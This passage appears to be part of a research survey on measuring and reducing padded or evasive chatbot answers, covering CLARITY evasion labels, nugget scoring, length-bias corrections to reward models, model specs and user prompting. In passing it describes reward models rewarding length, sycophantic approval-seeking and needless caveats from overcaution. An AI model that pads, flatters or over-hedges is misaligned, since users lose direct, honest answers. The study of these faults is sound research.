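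The answer to the reserve question, 7.5 months, has to be calculated. The source documents might contain the $60 billion and the $8 billion but not the result of dividing them. If an assessor takes the required points from those documents, a reply could get full marks for repeating both figures without dividing them. A list made this way is likely to omit any answer that has to be worked out, so the assessor should answer the question before writing the list.

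### The CLARITY labels for political answers

The most developed system for labeling avoidance comes from research on politicians. *I Never Said That* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) introduced a two-level classification of answers, which became the basis of a competition called CLARITY. The first level has three degrees of clarity, and the second divides these into nine finer labels. The replies in the table are invented.

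| Clarity | Finer label | What the reply does | Reply to the reserve question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | States the information requested | "Yes, for 7.5 months." |
| Ambivalent | Implicit | Conveys the answer without stating it | "Six months of imports cost $48 billion, and the bank has $60 billion." |
| Ambivalent | General | Lacks the detail requested | "Reserves like these tend to last a good while." |
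| Ambivalent | Partial | Gives only part of the answer | "The securities would cover nearly four months." |
| Ambivalent | Dodging | Ignores the question | "Our exporters had an excellent year." |
| Ambivalent | Deflection | Takes up the topic, then shifts the focus | "Reserves matter, but what counts is how well the bank manages them." |
| Clear non-reply | Declining | Refuses openly | "I can't comment on the bank's finances." |
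| Clear non-reply | Claims ignorance | Admits to not knowing | "I don't know what imports cost." |
| Clear non-reply | Clarification | Asks for more detail | "Do you mean goods only, or services too?" |

These labels don't depend on length, so a clear reply can contain any amount of padding. The three degrees of clarity also aren't a directness score, because the ambivalent group includes both dodges, which contain no useful information, and implicit replies, from which an attentive user can get everything they need. The finer labels are needed to separate the two.

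CLARITY was Task 6 of SemEval-2026, a set of competitions in which teams build systems to analyze language. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) drew its data from 287 interviews with four US presidents between 2006 and 2023. ChatGPT split multi-part questions into single ones, and three trained annotators checked the splits and labeled about 3,400 question-answer pairs. For the final evaluation, the organizers labeled 237 new pairs from 43 interviews.

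All three annotators labeled the same 317 pairs, so the organizers could measure their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.97 on distinguishing clear replies from clear non-replies, 0.71 on distinguishing clear replies from ambivalent ones, and 0.65 on distinguishing ambivalent replies from clear non-replies. Among the finer labels, agreement was lowest on distinguishing general from implicit replies, at 0.43, and was also low on distinguishing general replies from deflections, at 0.56. The padded reserve reply is certainly ambivalent, but it would probably be hard to give a finer label, because one annotator might call it general and another a deflection.

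### What the competition found

The competition scored systems by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages across labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A team called TeleAI won both parts, scoring 0.89 on the three degrees of clarity and 0.68 on the nine finer labels, where the median score was about 0.52. The team prompted a language model to choose the finer label first, then looked up which degree of clarity it belonged to.

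These scores are somewhat generous, because a system got credit for matching any annotator's label. The organizers' paper gives 0.68 as the best baseline for both parts, which makes TeleAI's result look like a large improvement on clarity and none on the finer labels. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tran Tan and Dinh Thien, 2026) reports that the organizers later revised the baselines to 0.82 for clarity and 0.57 for the finer labels, which puts TeleAI ahead by 7 and 11 points.

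The mistakes are more informative about chat replies than the rankings are. Tran Tan and Dinh Thien's best system, which used Grok-4-Fast, identified only 19 percent of dodges in a 308-pair test set. It also labeled 42 percent of implicit answers as explicit, and the researchers suspect that it often treated on-topic answers as direct ones. Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, found that concrete facts caused errors in their much smaller model. Their example is a politician who declines to comment on the budget but offers last year's numbers. On the final evaluation set, the model misclassified 20 of 117 ambivalent answers as clear replies, but none of the 35 open non-replies. Padded replies that avoid the question are on topic and full of concrete facts, so they seem likely to cause the same errors.

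Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim (2026), in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, raised GPT-5's score for classifying clarity from 64.4 to 71.5 out of 100 on the 308 pairs, mainly by adding descriptions of the finer labels to the definitions of the three degrees in its instructions. A list of the ways a reply can fail to answer might similarly help an automated judge of directness. GPT-5's remaining errors were mostly between clear and ambivalent replies, which people also disagree about how to separate.

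### Politicians and chatbots

Nobody appears to have published a test of the CLARITY labels on chatbot replies. In *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering*, Prahallad, Choudarypally and colleagues (2026) present their work as a step toward evaluating language models' answers, but the answers they tested came from the same presidential interviews. GPT-5.2 assigned the right degree of clarity to at most 64 percent of them and the right finer label to at most 34 percent. The first figure is unimpressive because a system could get close to it by always choosing "ambivalent", the label for about 59 percent of the competition's training answers.

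The labels transfer to another language. *PolERo* (Ștefan and Nisioi, 2026) applied them to 3,574 answers by five Romanian presidents. Agreement among three annotators was 0.84 for clarity and 0.68 for the finer labels, but only 0.46 for general answers and 0.36 for deflections. GPT-5.4 reached a macro-F1 of 0.76 for clarity and 0.67 for the finer labels, slightly higher than its scores on the English data. General, partial and deflecting answers tended to be substantially longer than direct ones. Chatbots may show the same pattern, but presidents can have motives for evasion that chatbots lack.

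Labeling AI replies may take more expertise than labeling interviews. Interview questions are mostly about policies and opinions, so an annotator can often tell whether the politician answered without being an expert. When a reply is about a programming error, an annotator may need to understand the error to tell whether a suggestion implies the answer. The labels also do not show whether a reply is at fault. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the British government's chatbot deliberately gives a partial answer when official guidance does not contain a complete one. CLARITY would class that reply as ambivalent, though it may be the best one available. The same team evaluates whether replies address the question separately from whether they include all the necessary details, which is similar to the distinction between directness and recall here.

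A first test on chatbots could use questions with known answers. People would label each reply by the CLARITY definitions and try to answer the question from the reply alone. If they could usually work out the answer from replies labeled implicit but not from those labeled general, the finer labels would be worth using.

### Disagreement over the required points

Precision and recall depend on which points are on the list, and reasonable people will write different lists. If the reserve question's list contains only the verdict and the gold caveat, for example, the one-line answer's recall rises from 2/4 to 2/2, while the 12-statement reply's precision drops from 2/12 to zero. Directness stays the same for both, which is another reason to score it separately.

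Lists can differ far more than this. In a trial run of the news-report exercise, Lawrie and colleagues had language models write the nugget questions from passages that assessors had highlighted, which produced an average of 146 per request. In the main run, assessors first decided which broad questions a good report should answer and then wrote nuggets to fit them, which produced an average of 16. A report containing 12 of the listed points would have a recall of 8 percent on a list of 146 and 75 percent on a list of 16. Long lists also make padding harder to detect, because nearly anything on the topic will match an item on the list.

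Some of the disagreement is about who is asking. Eleven of the requests in that exercise came in two versions, with the same task but a different description of the person who wanted the report. An economist and a schoolchild who ask about the same reserves need different answers, and scoring with a list that ignores this will penalize a good reply to one of them. The assessor should therefore write down who the user is and what they want to do with the answer. Two people can then write lists independently and score the reply against both. If the reply looks padded on one list but not on the other, they should report a range.

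### Open-ended questions

Some requests can't be answered with a single verdict. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, handle these by dividing each request into at most ten smaller topics. GPT-4.1 models drafted the topics and people reviewed them. A request about the impact of sports on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture, business, equipment, training and mindset, ended up with nine. An assessor could score directness for each topic and find, for example, that a reply answers six of the nine.

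The paper's sample answer, written by Qwen3 32B, opens with a sentence that repeats nearly the whole request and adds only that sports have these effects. A lenient assessor could give that one vague sentence credit for most of the nine topics. Upadhyay and colleagues' prompt for judging source passages has a useful rule against this. A passage must cover a topic in detail, and "mere mentions or vague references do not qualify". The prompt also lowers a passage's grade for irrelevant extra material. Both rules would also suit the grading of answers.

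Precision is less meaningful for broad requests, because no list can include every fact that a good survey might contain. The deletion test still works if the assessor asks whether removing a statement would leave the user knowing less about what they asked. The assessor would keep a sentence about unequal pay for female athletes, but could delete the sample answer's closing sentence, which begins "These interwoven factors highlight sports' dual role", with little loss.

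### Errors in automatic labels

Scoring many replies usually means having a language model label the statements, and its mistakes can shrink the measured difference between padded and direct replies. Suppose the model labels 10 percent of statements wrongly. In the 12-statement reply, it would on average miss 0.2 of the two required points and wrongly accept one of the other ten statements. Measured precision would average 2.8/12, or 23 percent, instead of 17. For the direct reply, measured precision would average 90 percent instead of 100.

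Models and people can also apply different standards. Pradeep and colleagues' assessors judged that answers fully supported 35.6 percent of the nuggets, while GPT-4o, using the same nuggets, judged that they fully supported 27.2 percent. GPT-4o chose "partly supported" almost three times as often as the assessors. If every system's score falls by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but the scores are not comparable with scores from people.

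Errors matter most for directness, because it is a single label and one mistake reverses it. They are a bigger problem when avoidance is rare. Suppose 5 percent of replies avoid the question, and a judge catches 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the direct replies. Out of 1,000 replies, it will correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag about 48, so more than half of the flagged replies will have answered the question. A researcher who wants to report a rate of avoidance therefore needs people to read the flagged replies, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many the judge missed.

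## Ways to get direct answers, and what they cost

Developers can try to get shorter or more direct replies by fixing the reward model, writing rules for the chat model, or adding settings to their products. Users can only change what they ask for. Most of these methods target length, so they can make a reply shorter without making it answer the question.

### Scoring length separately

The simplest repair to a reward model is to subtract a penalty, so that the chat model trains on

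r − αL

where r is the reward model's score, L is the number of tokens in the reply and α is a number the developer picks. If α is 0.003, then 200 extra tokens cost 0.6. That cancels an undeserved advantage of 0.6, but it takes just as much away from a reply that needed those 200 tokens.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) has the reward model give each reply two scores instead, q for quality and ℓ for length. Their sum has to predict which reply annotators chose:

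P(A preferred to B) = σ((q_A + ℓ_A) − (q_B + ℓ_B))

An extra term in the training pushes the correlation between q and length toward 0, and the correlation between ℓ and length toward 1. The developers then discard ℓ and train the chat model on q alone. Suppose a long reply scores 0.6 higher than a short one on ℓ and 0.2 lower on q. Its combined score is 0.4 higher, which means annotators are predicted to choose it about 60 percent of the time. But the chat model learns only from q, which is higher for the short reply.

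This removed nearly all of the correlation between reward and length. The researchers also compared methods at equal reply lengths, because the judge might have favored long replies. Chat models trained on q did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary one had a length penalty, a cap on extreme rewards and a larger search for good settings. The length penalty alone helped somewhat. Keeping the chat model closer to its starting point also limited length, but the replies improved less.

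ODIN's extra term measures a straight-line relation between length and score, but Zhao and colleagues found that scores rise steeply with length among short replies and then level off. They therefore trained a small second model to learn this curve by predicting the reward from length alone. They train the reward model to predict annotators' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the second model's predictions. They alternate between training the two models so that the fitted curve stays accurate as the reward model changes.

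The table shows their comparison on Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns give the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices. For the other two, the researchers trained a chat model on each reward model's choices, then used length-controlled AlpacaEval to compare its replies with the starting model's.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer reply | Accuracy when people chose the shorter reply | Average reply, in characters | Win rate |
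|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 1,089 | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 980 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 1,044 | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 757 | 62.2% |

The fitted curve made replies 30 percent shorter and raised the win rate. ODIN shortened them by only 4 percent on the same model, but by 20 percent on a second model, Gemma2-9B. Qwen's overall accuracy hardly changed with the fitted curve, going from 70.1 to 69.8 percent.

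The first column shows where the correction made the reward model less accurate. When people had chosen the longer reply, the model with the fitted curve picked the wrong one 26 percent of the time, up from 19 percent. With Gemma2-9B the error rate rose from 19 to 31 percent. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is not a real loss, because a model that always picked the longer reply would score 100 percent on those pairs. That is a fair criticism of the old accuracy figure, but people presumably chose some of those longer replies because they contained something the reader needed, and the corrected model now undervalues more of them. The researchers also doubt that people's preferences are entirely independent of length, since users sometimes ask for detail.

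### Making scores independent of length

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start from a stricter idea, that changing only a reply's length should not change its score. Nobody can observe the same reply at a different length, so they instead sort replies into bands by length and penalize the reward model if its scores are distributed differently from one band to another. They acknowledge that a reward model could have the same distribution of scores in every band and still score a reply differently when only its length changes.

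The condition can also penalize careful answers. If these tend to be longer, a reward model has to mark them down to give every length band the same distribution of scores. A second version of the method reduces this problem by comparing preferred replies only with each other, and rejected replies only with each other. With this version, long replies can still score higher on average if people preferred more of them.

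The researchers trained a small Llama model with both versions. At a given length, its replies beat the starting model's more often than did those of a model trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. As the researchers strengthened the new penalty, the reward model ranked shorter replies higher. They did not test whether the replies were correct or complete, so the experiment shows a weaker preference for length but does not show that the answers improved.

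Their other experiments show that the method can reduce accuracy. In one, they trained models to label reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as food. On test reviews that mentioned the topic, the second version raised average accuracy from 70 to 99 percent for Yelp reviews but lowered it from 74 to 58 percent for movie reviews. With the movie reviews, the penalty evidently removed something useful along with the bias, and the paper leaves the reason to future work.

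### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Retraining a reward model is expensive, so *One Bias After Another* alters one that is already finished. A reward model converts each reply into a long list of numbers, h, and then turns that list into a score. The researchers took correct solutions to school mathematics problems in a concise and a verbose version, and averaged the lists for each kind. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then remove whatever part of h lies along it:

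h′ = h − (p · h)p

Two replies whose lists differ only along p now get the same score.

One test had five reward models choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. The correct solution was either concise, averaging 171 words, or verbose, averaging 477. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words. A reward model unaffected by padding would pick the correct solution equally often whether it was concise or verbose.

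| Reward model | Picked the concise correct solution | Picked the verbose correct solution | The same, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The correction helped three of the five models pick a verbose correct solution over an incorrect one. Skywork-Llama-8B's gain was too small to be statistically significant. DeBERTa got much worse, as it should have, because this older model does no better than chance on concise solutions. Its 83.7 percent came from a bias toward extra words rather than correctness.

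The four newer models had the opposite fault. Adding words to a correct solution made them more likely to choose a wrong one, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell almost to chance. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for long replies, and the paper suggests this overcorrected. These models can still score longer replies higher on general chat questions, perhaps because extra text is more often useful there. A developer who tests only whether a model prefers long replies could therefore miss that it penalizes them, and a chat model trained on these models' scores might learn to leave out steps that a reader needs.

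The correction seems to reduce general accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1 to 69.3 percent on RewardBench 2. The practical gain in correctness was also small. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

The same method failed on sycophancy. It could not make reward models agree less with users who were wrong without also making them agree less with users who were right. Verbosity is apparently easier than agreement to separate from quality, at least in mathematics, where the researchers could add words without changing the answer.

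### Reward models and expressions of doubt

A model that learns to be direct may also learn to hide its doubts. *One Bias After Another* tested this by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer. When the correct answer began with this phrase, the reward models picked it over an incorrect one less often, by an average of 22.6 points. They also usually preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer stated with doubt.

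Removing the direction for uncertainty cut the average penalty to almost nothing, but it also weakened a useful preference for plainly stated correct answers. On questions where the newer reward models could identify the right answer, they had scored a plain statement of it above a hesitant one at least 85 percent of the time on every test. After the removal, the rate fell to between 56 and 77 percent. A chat model trained on the corrected scores might hedge on questions it can answer correctly.

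None of these reward-model studies measured whether replies answered the question. Retraining on paired rewrites came closer to rewarding answers, because it directly lowered the scores of vague replies.

### Developers' rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" as a default rule in the first version, from 2024. A version from early 2025 had a section called "Use appropriate style", with what OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* calls "default guidance on formatting and delivery".

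OpenAI's October 29, 2026 revision of its Model Spec drops much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and relies more on the model's judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "understand human intentions and values" to handle situations their instructions do not cover. The revision also adds a subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

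Relying on the model's judgment is arguably a better way to reduce padding than a rule about length, because how much to write depends on what the user needs. A model that understood why someone was asking about six months of imports would see that they needed a yes or a no. The drawback is that an outsider can't check the model's judgment without knowing the user's purpose, whereas they could check a word limit by counting.

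In the new text of its Model Spec, OpenAI also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Preference training can produce this fault when annotators approve of replies that merely look thorough. Mowshowitz adds that the Spec's guidelines are still weak defaults, which a user's apparent wishes can override without an explicit instruction.

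These are aims, and OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites Reuters. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' behavior against the Spec, which they call "a north star". But they published in March, so their results concern an earlier version, and a score for following the whole Spec would not measure how often a model pads its answers or avoids questions.

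The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should not be deliberately vague, and that a model can decline to answer without being vague. It also lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant. These passages correspond fairly well to question avoidance and padding, but they state Anthropic's aims and are not evidence of how Claude behaves.

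### Settings and system prompts

Some developers offer a setting for length. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it let programmers choose low, medium or high verbosity for the model's replies. A separate setting controls how much the model reasons beforehand, so a programmer can ask for a short reply without asking for less reasoning. Anthropic's effort setting, introduced for Claude Opus 4.5 later that year, affects both the reasoning and the reply, so lowering it to get a shorter answer may also reduce the reasoning.

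A verbosity setting applies to every question in the same way, however much explanation the answer needs.

A system prompt can instead tie length to the question. The one for Claude 3 asked for concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to more complex or open-ended ones. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* quotes it and says that, in 2024, its researchers knew of no reported systematic evaluation of such prompts. The instruction is sensible, but a complex question can have a one-word answer.

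### Setting a word limit

Users can set a length limit themselves, and it is easy to test whether models follow it. The table shows how six models did on the 802 requests in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*. Replies over the limit counted as losses, and a judge that wasn't shown the limit compared the rest with a baseline reply. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Exceeded the limit | Beat the baseline | Beat the baseline, among replies within the limit |
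|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24% |

Keeping to a limit and writing a good reply were quite separate abilities. Llama 3 8B kept to the limit most often but had the weakest replies, while GPT-4 Turbo broke it about half the time but usually won when it didn't. The last column isn't a fair ranking, because each model kept to the limit on a different set of requests. These models are also more than two years old, and newer ones may well keep to limits more often.

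The researchers showed that training can improve this. They took pairs of replies that people had already compared and added word limits to the requests. Suppose people preferred a 150-word reply to a 90-word one. With a limit of 160 words, the longer reply still wins. With a limit of 120, it loses because it is too long. The model thus learns that the right length depends on the request, whereas most repairs to reward models apply one correction to every question. Models trained this way broke fewer limits and won more comparisons. (The paper says that the limits reversed 1,083 of the original preferences, but its own rule and counts imply 1,894.)

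A length limit has to leave room for the answer, but users often can't know in advance how long the answer needs to be. If a user asks for an answer about the reserves in at most five words, the model can reply "Yes, for 7.5 months" but can't include the caveat about the gold. Asking for the answer and "only the caveats that could change it" leaves the length to the model, so the response may be too long or too short.

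### Short answers to mistaken questions

Asking a model to be brief can also make it less accurate. In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (2025), Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems, reported that instructions to answer briefly made most of the models in its Phare benchmark more likely to produce false statements. In the worst cases, the models' resistance to producing false statements fell by 20 percent.

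Giskard's explanation is that a convincing correction usually takes more words than going along with a mistake. One of its examples is a request to say briefly why Japan won the Second World War. A model can invent a reason in one sentence, but to answer correctly it has to reject the premise and perhaps say what happened instead, which may look like failing to do what the user asked.

The same thing can happen with the reserve question. Suppose a user writes, "Now that the bank has pledged its gold, how many months of imports can it pay for?" If the bank has not pledged any gold, these replies are possible:

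> 4.5 months.

> The bank has not pledged its gold, so it can pay for 7.5 months.

The first reply is shorter and looks more direct, but it is wrong. The second could be cut to "Its gold isn't pledged, so 7.5 months". However, a user who has read that the bank did pledge its gold would have no reason to believe the shortened version. The evidence would take another sentence or two, which would not be padding because they support the answer.

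The models in Giskard's report date from early 2025 or before, so the effect may be larger or smaller now. In the CitizenQuery-UK experiment, a prompt with sample answers and a request for concision barely changed the scores of two somewhat newer models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and ChatGPT 5.2. This is only mildly reassuring, because the questions contained no mistakes for the models to correct.

A better test would be to ask current models the same questions with and without a false premise, and to ask each version with and without a request for brevity. If brevity caused errors only when the premise was false, developers could keep default replies short and tell the model to write more when it needs to correct a mistake in the question.

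### Asking for the answer itself

A user who wants an answer can ask for one instead of asking for fewer words. One way is to ask for the verdict first:

> Could the bank pay for six months of imports without borrowing? Start with yes or no, then give the number of months and anything that could change the answer.

The padded reply about gold, securities and IMF claims would fail this request, even though it could meet a generous word limit. The user can see the failure at once, without checking a paragraph for a missing conclusion. People can also stop reading after the first line if that is all they need.

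Putting the answer first carries a risk for models that do not reason before replying. Such a model, if it has to begin with "yes" or "no", gives its verdict before writing out the calculation, and may then produce a justification for a wrong verdict. A model with a separate reasoning stage can do the calculation first. For other models, the user could ask for the working first and the verdict on its own line at the end.

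Users can also tell the model what decision they have to make, which shows it what is relevant. Given "I have to report whether this bank passes a six-month test", the model can leave out the date of special drawing rights and the usual three-month benchmark but keep the caveat about the gold. This serves much the same purpose as the list of required points in the scoring procedure, but the user doesn't have to know the points in advance. The drawback is that the model may tailor its reply too closely to the stated decision and fail to mention that the user has picked the wrong test for their purpose.

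Neither request needs a word limit, and a word limit can't replace them because a short reply can still avoid the question. For example, "That depends on how strong the reserves are" meets a ten-word limit without giving an answer.

Requiring an answer may make the model guess. A model that lacks the cost of imports cannot honestly follow the instruction "Start with yes or no." The user can fix this by writing "Start with yes, no or can't tell, and if you can't tell, say what is missing." Allowing that answer can make a big difference, as it did for the model that Wang, Yang and colleagues trained to say "I don't know". It might also lead a model to answer "can't tell" when it could work out the answer, but requiring it to name what is missing gives the user something to check. In the reserve example, if the model listed the monthly cost of imports as missing after the user had supplied it,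 the user would see the mistake.
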